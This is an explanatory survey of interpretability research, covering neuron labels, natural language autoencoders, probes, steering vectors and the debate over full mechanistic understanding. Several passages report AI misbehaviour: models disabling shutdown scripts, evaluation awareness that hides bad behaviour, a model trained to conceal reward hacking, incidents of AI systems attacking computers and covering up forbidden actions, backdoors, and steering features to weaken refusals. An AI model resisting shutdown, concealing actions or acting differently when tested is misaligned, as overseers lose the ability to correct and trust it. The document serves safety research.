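A perfect label scores 1, and a label that doesn't help at all scores about 0. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cats, and we compare two labels on one sentence:

| Token | Real activation | Guess from "animals" | Guess from "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
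| My | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.77** | **0.98** |

The loop would select "dogs", which is the better label. But the label "subject of the sentence" leads to the same guesses here, so it also scores 0.98. On "A cat chased my dog home", that label's score falls to 0. The score can't distinguish a label for what a unit responds to from a label for something correlated with it, so a label that scores well on one set of texts may fail on another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

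Later methods test labels with simpler tasks. In a *detection* test, a language model sees a mixture of passages and picks out those that should activate the feature if the label is right. This takes one answer per passage, while simulation takes one per token. In a *fuzzing* test, a program highlights some tokens in a passage and the language model judges whether they match the label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) changes the labeling step by training a language model to write a label from a feature's direction alone, so nobody has to collect passages for each new feature.

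All these labels describe when a unit is active, but not how its activity affects the output. *ADAG* therefore adds a second description for each group of nodes, covering what the group contributes to.

### Agents that form and test hypotheses

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) treat a feature's label as a hypothesis that an AI agent should try to disprove. Their system has two loops and works mainly on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2, a family of open language models from Google.

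One loop finds features that a user asks for, such as those related to Spanish. The agent runs prompts in several languages through the model, groups prompts with similar activations, and uses statistical tests to find features that respond much more to one group than to the rest. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

The other loop explains a feature. The agent proposes several labels, and for each it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the gap in activation between the two sets. Then it revises the label to improve the weakest scores and tests it again. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

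For one feature, the first label was about expressions of knowledge in texts on technology and troubleshooting. The controls showed that the feature's main trigger was informal French, which the label had missed. All four revised labels mentioned French.

The overall results are less convincing than this example. In the experiments, one original label competed with four revised ones. A revised label came first for 83% of features when Claude 4 Sonnet ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The same seven measures guided the revisions and picked the winner, which should have favoured the revised labels. Haklay and colleagues' agent also gained little from designing its own experiments.

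The agent can also test what a feature does. It found a direction associated with prompts about explosives and pushed the activations the opposite way. The model then became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illegal request and answered a harmless question normally. The test covered only a few prompts, but it is evidence of how the direction affects behaviour, which a label score doesn't measure.

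Whole circuits are even harder to read, and a specialist may need hours to interpret one attribution graph. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues built agents that read these graphs. A person asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents answer by using tools to follow the graph's edges from node to node. For some tasks, they can also strengthen or weaken a feature to see what changes. A new task needs written instructions and suitable tools, but no further training.

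Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: spotting irrelevant features behind the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads one piece of information from activations), extracting knowledge from models trained to hide it, and getting past a model's safeguards by changing features. On each task, it matched or beat purpose-built methods that didn't use the graph. The person gets an answer they can read, but unless they go back to the graph, they are relying on the agents' account of it, and research by AI agents is itself difficult to check.

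### Turning activations into text

The tool that led Anthropic to the faulty translations is a *natural language autoencoder*, which the company introduced in May 2026. It rebuilds activations as a sparse autoencoder does, but from a short English text instead of a list of features. Two language models do this, and both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$.
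2. The *reconstructor* has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, without seeing $h$, and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation.

Training both models reduces the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \| h - R(z) \|^2 \,\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of words, which gradients can't pass through. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The versions for three Claude models recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

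When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

To test whether the tool helps people find hidden problems, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Its training data included invented research about these errors. One result was that the model added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of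 the time, even with other interpretability methods.

Agents with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts. When agents could search the early training data, they often found the invented research almost at once, and the descriptions were nearly a distraction. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model with the secret motive, so the useful text may have come from its own memory of the invented research rather than from the activation. That text would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the tool reads activations accurately.

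Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from real use. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions contained such signs 16% of the time, though the model's output never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% on ordinary conversations. It tended to fall when researchers rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation only reflected how artificial a prompt looks. In that case the descriptions would be based on a real difference but explain it incorrectly.

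### What the training rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the reconstruction error stays the same if the verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes and the reconstructor swaps them back before using the text. A person who read that text would believe the opposite of the truth. A good reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

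The text has stayed readable so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did almost as well as before. These changes should have broken any private code between the two models. But the readability seems to come from the initial summaries and the penalty. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

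The accuracy of the descriptions is a bigger problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check descriptions against the passages that produced the activations. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

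When Lek and colleagues trained new versions for three models, false content and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, but the descriptions also became more useful. A language model given only the description picked the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. Even when most of a description's claims are wrong, it can evidently carry a lot of information about the passage.

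Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the training depends on true starting summaries. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Claude then graded the claims both autoencoders made, giving partial credit for partly true ones.

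| Initial summaries | Variation recovered | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although hardly any of the claims in its text were true. Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared within 100 rounds. False statements can survive because they may still help the reconstructor, for instance by being on roughly the right topic. The results come from one small model and little training data. Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 did better, and that 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true.

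Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for recurring themes and not to rely on single claims. Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn this way. The reader, a language model, used the descriptions to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the others had one or two false details. A score of 0% means that the description helped no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% is perfect. The reader scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%.

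That comparison may seem unfair, because the tool is meant to reveal what the conversation doesn't, such as why the model behaved as it did. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour found by running models on real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

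Karvonen and colleagues gave another agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent's predictions did not improve with natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or models trained to answer questions about activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

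This is hard to reconcile with the secret-motive test, in which the descriptions did help. Anthropic had deliberately trained that motive into the model, which may have made it unusually easy to find. The tasks also differ. An auditor can find a motive by noticing a suspicious phrase, while predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what caused what.

### Rewarding explanations for being right

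If training rewards the wrong thing, researchers can try changing the reward. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a language model rewards claims the passage supports and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate and did little harm to most other abilities. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

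They also found that descriptions can reveal information that a model encodes but can't output. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language, a writer's age group or a book's historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the descriptions may be less useful to a stronger model.

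The new reward covers only claims that someone can check against the passage. Auditors most want claims about what the model was doing with the passage, but there is no such reference for checking those. Training on checkable claims might make these other claims more accurate too, or it might only make them more convincing.

Barez proposes that an explanation is good if it lets an expert notice when the model is wrong, and has failed if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. This standard doesn't depend on reconstruction. Under this agenda, the doctor could object to the iron-deficiency assumption in ordinary language. An AI agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about which parts of the model are responsible, locate them, compare ways of editing them, and make a permanent change. It would then check for side effects, since the model must still consider iron deficiency in other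 patients.

This is still a plan, and another of Barez's examples shows one of its risks. A patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave the flight almost no weight. In the example, the better answer is jet lag, and the system adjusts the model to take such context into account in future. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung. The explanation was useful because it exposed the neglected flight, but the correction could still endanger later patients because the person reading the explanation drew the wrong conclusion from it.

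### What a fluent description leaves out

People who doubt that readable explanations are enough can point out that a description may sound complete while omitting most of what a part does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two halves: this state responds to words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first half alone, so the second half could be false or missing without affecting the score. Even a perfect description would cover only one activation at one layer, not how later layers use it. Unlike an unreadable list of numbers, a readable description could make people think they know the mechanism when they know only roughly what the activation is about.

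Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer that a description is a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. In another case, the model gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and shifted the model's activations along the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. On this view, a description that leaves out a great deal is still useful if it suggests the right experiment.

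Šekrst and Geld accept that this works for ordinary behaviour, but they argue that independent checks are missing where people need them most, such as when a released model has a hidden goal. They add that the experiment with rewards shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it amounts to a belief about rewards. Someone deciding whether to release a model may not need to know that, because if changing an activation stops the harmful behaviour, they can use that result either way.

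Omission is harder to address, because readers can test only the hypotheses that occur to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Someone reading the descriptions would then have no reason to look for the backdoor.

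## The view that a full account of the mechanism is the wrong aim

ARC, Tegmark and Omohundro, and the researchers who want readable descriptions disagree about who or what should use an explanation, but all want to know how the network works. Researchers who call their approach *pragmatic* start from a safety problem, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They try the simplest methods first and judge each method by whether it solves the problem better than the alternatives, not by what it reveals about the mechanism.

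### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders still fail to reproduce part of the activations, and larger ones keep finding concepts that smaller ones left out. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may take over its function, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. Models also now reason at length, use tools and hold long exchanges, and most interpretability methods work poorly on such behaviour.

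The team thinks some of a network's structure is clear and explains the main features of its behaviour. The rest is a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team believes interpretability has succeeded where researchers concentrated on the clear part. It doesn't rule out complete reverse engineering, but considers it one bet among several.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers responded with a *steering vector*, a direction that they add to or subtract from a model's activations:

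$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h_{\text{test}}$ is the activation on a prompt like "you're in a test", $h_{\text{real}}$ is the activation on one like "you are talking to a real user", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. Researchers got this result without having worked out how Sonnet recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better than the vector from this one pair of prompts.

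DeepMind acknowledges a weakness in the 8% figure. The vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind doesn't believe this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

The team calls a problem like this a *proxy task*. Researchers can measure success on it today, and it stands in for a goal they can't yet test, such as stopping future models from acting differently when they are being evaluated. A proxy can be misleading, though, because a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

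Researchers sometimes don't need to look inside a model to explain its behaviour. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and told it that the machine would shut down before the model could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down". Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

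### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of that year because it was unclear whether better scores made the autoencoders more useful. The team then began comparing them with simpler tools on practical tasks.

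The most important of these is the *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} h + b)}}$$

To train a probe for harmful requests, researchers run the network on examples that people have labelled, with $y_i = 1$ for harmful and $y_i = 0$ for harmless. They then adjust the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

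$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p(h_i)) \,\right]$$

which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. The network itself doesn't change. Since it computes $h$ anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a comparison on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, meaning text designed to get past a model's safeguards, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

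The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do better on the new prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it has many chances to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer such chances.

The opposite happened. Smith and colleagues scored each probe by how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features was almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but distinctly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

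This is partly because sparse autoencoders discard relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly here. The experiment can't show how much each problem contributed.

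The autoencoders helped the researchers find mistakes in their data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed several such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers many more datasets and reaches a similar conclusion. Combining sparse autoencoders with simpler methods gave no consistent improvement over the simpler methods alone, which could also find faults in the data. Smith and colleagues write that no single negative result should count for much, but that a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then. DeepMind gave the research lower priority but did not abandon it. Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders good at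 suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but says probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

### What a probe lacks

The question marks show how a probe can go wrong. Suppose an activation contains just two numbers. The first is 1 if a request is harmful, and the second is 1 if it is an instruction and not a question. If every harmful training example is an instruction and every harmless one is a question, the two numbers always agree, and training has no reason to prefer either. It might give each a weight of 4 and set $b$ to −4:

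| Prompt | Harmful? | Instruction? | Total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction (in training) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Harmless question (in training) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| Harmless instruction (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Harmful question (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The probe is right about every prompt it has been given but useless on the other two kinds. Smith and colleagues' probe passed a demanding test of this sort by working on two unfamiliar jailbreaks, but that gives no general reason to expect it to work on the next one. Knowing the mechanism could give such a reason. Someone who knew that the model's own refusals depended only on the first number could predict that rewording an instruction as a question wouldn't change them.

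Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and several other methods can also give plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Such a network still passes on information about its input, and a probe may find it. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. This is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to flag harmful requests.

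A probe is the simplest rival to the formal explanations that ARC hopes to give to machines. It too predicts something about a network without anyone understanding the mechanism, and it already works on large models. But it needs labelled examples, and there may be none in the cases that worry ARC most. In Christiano's vault example, people can label only the cases in which they know whether the diamond is still there. A probe trained on those cases might learn to detect whether the cameras will show a diamond, and a thief who tampers with the cameras would then fool it.

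A probe also classifies one run of the network at a time, so using one to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic would still require sampling runs. Monitoring a model in use happens one run at a time anyway, so a probe has a clear advantage there, although false alarms can be a problem. If a model answers a billion requests a day and a probe wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests, it will raise about a million false alarms a day.

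### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms in neural networks fully, by splitting the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

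One of Lindsey's reasons complicates the advice to start with the simplest method. DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading Gemini's written reasoning, but newer models' written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, researchers will need to look inside models more often, even if they have given up on a full account.

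Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what influenced its decision. They can often make progress on these questions without a complete description of the network.

The team now builds tools that translate activations into words, including natural language autoencoders and the *Jacobian lens*. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens and an improved version of it. The lens measures how small changes to a layer's activations affect what the network computes later, averages these measurements over many positions in text, and uses the average to read out concepts from any activation at that layer. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average, so the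 improved version sorts activations into clusters, takes a separate average for each, and learns to ignore clusters that give poor readings. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original does, but it doesn't trace how the network got from one step to the next.

Anthropic now monitors its models in everyday use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey warns that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the high rate of false claims researchers have found in the output of natural language autoencoders.

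### Whether a full account is possible

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) advise people to assume that complete reverse engineering won't work, though DeepMind thinks it still might. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or under a kilobyte. If a text a billion times smaller could capture what the model does, they argue, developers wouldn't have needed such a large model. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

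This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a short account of one behaviour. It has little force against ARC, which doesn't need explanations to be short. The point about unusual cases also applies to probes and steering vectors, which compress far more than a circuit does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which finds and changes broad patterns of activity across many neurons. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 used a similar technique. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stake in this approach, since they describe using it in their own research to make models more honest and harder to attack.

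They also cite the field's record, calling the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, does one task. The researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists successes that this verdict leaves out. In 2013, researchers used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that was the best available at the time. Later, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences helped others design better alternatives to the transformer. These examples show that the research has had some benefit. But they improved networks' performance rather than their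 safety, and they came from partial understanding, which DeepMind recommends pursuing.

### The case for still trying

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from December 2025, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and match the network more rigorously, and argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. That might matter in cases like the Sonnet result, where subtracting the vector may have removed the model's belief that it was in a test or pushed the model towards bad behaviour. More behavioural tests could make one explanation more likely, but someone who knew the mechanism could check which had happened.

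Another objection, from *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that if methods survive only by beating simple alternatives on some task, the field will keep those that score well rather than those that lead to understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years.

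DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should simply follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks too many already do, and that they should still test their ideas on something measurable. They can test understanding itself. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. In another test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

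Such tests need a known answer, and nobody has one for a goal that a model develops by itself. The hidden-goal test was also easier than a real investigation would be, because the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. As a result, some investigators could succeed with little more than a clever text search. DeepMind says it is "highly unclear" whether such a search would work in a real investigation.

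## Are the mechanisms within human understanding?

ARC is willing to give up readable explanations because it expects the structure of real networks to be too complex for people. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect any explanation that fits in a person's head to leave out the dangerous cases. People who want readable explanations assume that both are too pessimistic. The disagreement is partly about what networks are like inside, which researchers can investigate, but "people can understand it" may mean several things:

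- A person can look at one part, such as a neuron, and say correctly what it does.
- A person can follow how the parts interact to produce a behaviour.
- One person can hold an account of the whole network in mind.

Evidence that people understand a network's parts doesn't show that they understand how those parts interact. In GPT-2's name circuit, all 26 heads belong to labelled classes, but an automatic search found groups of heads whose combined function nobody could explain. Even a perfect understanding of that circuit would cover only one behaviour of one small model.

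### Explanatory optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* as the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, meaning to do well on new inputs. Readable explanations depend on this assumption, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

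Their argument starts from the fact that some data can be compressed. A list of a pendulum's positions over time can be very long, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. The world contains many regularities like this, and training data reflects them. A network that generalises must have learned some of them, so it should contain something more compact than a list of answers.

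That doesn't show that people could understand it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file compresses a document but is no easier to understand. So the conjecture goes beyond the claim that networks contain structure, which ARC also believes.

The conjecture also covers only mechanisms that generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase might be closer to a memorised answer than to a general algorithm, so even if the conjecture is true, it could be of little help with some of the behaviour that worries people most.

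It is hard to say what would refute the view that people can understand these mechanisms, because an optimist can always blame researchers' tools when they fail to understand a network. A convincing counterexample would need a network that generalises well, an account of its algorithm that is known to be right, and capable people who still couldn't follow the account after good teaching and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a faithful explanation could help to show that the account is right. It requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate values at each layer as well as its outputs. The tiny networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* would be a sensible place to look for a counterexample, since nobody could blame failure there on the network's size.

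### The cat-and-car neuron

Much of the pessimism about whether people can understand the parts of a neural network comes from a few examples. The most famous is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit of study. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons, and researchers began training sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features.

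Nick Cammarata helped establish this view. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented a circuit in InceptionV1 as evidence of superposition, and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology news report, describes how Cammarata re-examined the neuron. Researchers had relied on a program that synthesises an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training set contains many cats and dogs, these images tended to include whiskers and fur whatever the neuron was for. Cammarata constrained the program so that its images activated the network more like real images do, and he also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

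Under the new interpretation, the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cats and cars had seemed unrelated because researchers were thinking about kinds of object rather than shapes.

An imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things, so the V-shape explanation has to predict the neuron's responses to more than cats and cars. Its responses to the flames and the fireboat are encouraging, because nobody would have guessed them from the old description. In a stricter test, researchers would choose V-shaped and round objects, including some round-faced cats, before measuring the neuron.

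The 2020 circuit seemed to show the network storing a car feature among several dog neurons, for later layers to recover. According to Leiphone, however, those neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs dominated the synthesised images because the training set contained so many dogs. Cammarata found nothing in later layers that recovers a car feature from the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

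### An image model that one person mostly understands

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. When researchers first studied the original, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In the new version, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable.

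The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron to represent unrelated things. In one experiment that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons came to represent broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

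These results concern a network that sorts photographs into categories people had already named. Its last layer comes just before those names, so it may be one of the easiest places to find neurons that match human concepts. But Cammarata calls the model "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". Few researchers have been able to say anything like that about a whole network and not only its parts, though it is still one expert's impression. A good test would be whether he can predict the model's mistakes on unusual pictures.

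### How many jobs a neuron has

Language models have no built-in list of categories. They also use a kind of neuron that can output a positive or a negative number. If $a$ is the neuron's activation and $w$ is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron, it adds

$$\Delta h = a\,w$$

to the residual stream. A positive activation pushes the stream in one direction and a negative one pushes it in the opposite direction, so the two sides may have different jobs. Cammarata calls them *poles* and counts each one separately.

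In early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

He explains most of the apparent exceptions with what he calls *recursive generalization*. As training goes on, a neuron starts responding to cases related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at the trained network and hadn't seen how one led to the other during training.

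The 90% figure depends on the cut-off below which the auditor ignores a neuron's activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Suppose it outputs 10 for the *Titanic*, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. An auditor would find one job with a cut-off of 5, two related jobs with a cut-off of 3, and three with a cut-off of 1. The figure also depends on the layer, and on whether the auditor counts similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two.

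Mistakes can also change the count in the other direction. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. When Cammarata looked more closely at small sets of neurons and counted only strong activations, about 97% did something other than combine things arbitrarily. He doesn't think the exact score matters much, but says he kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

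He contrasts these results with two from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. OpenAI scored labels by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, while the new estimate counts the jobs a neuron seems to have. The models and tools have also changed.

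### Testing the descriptions

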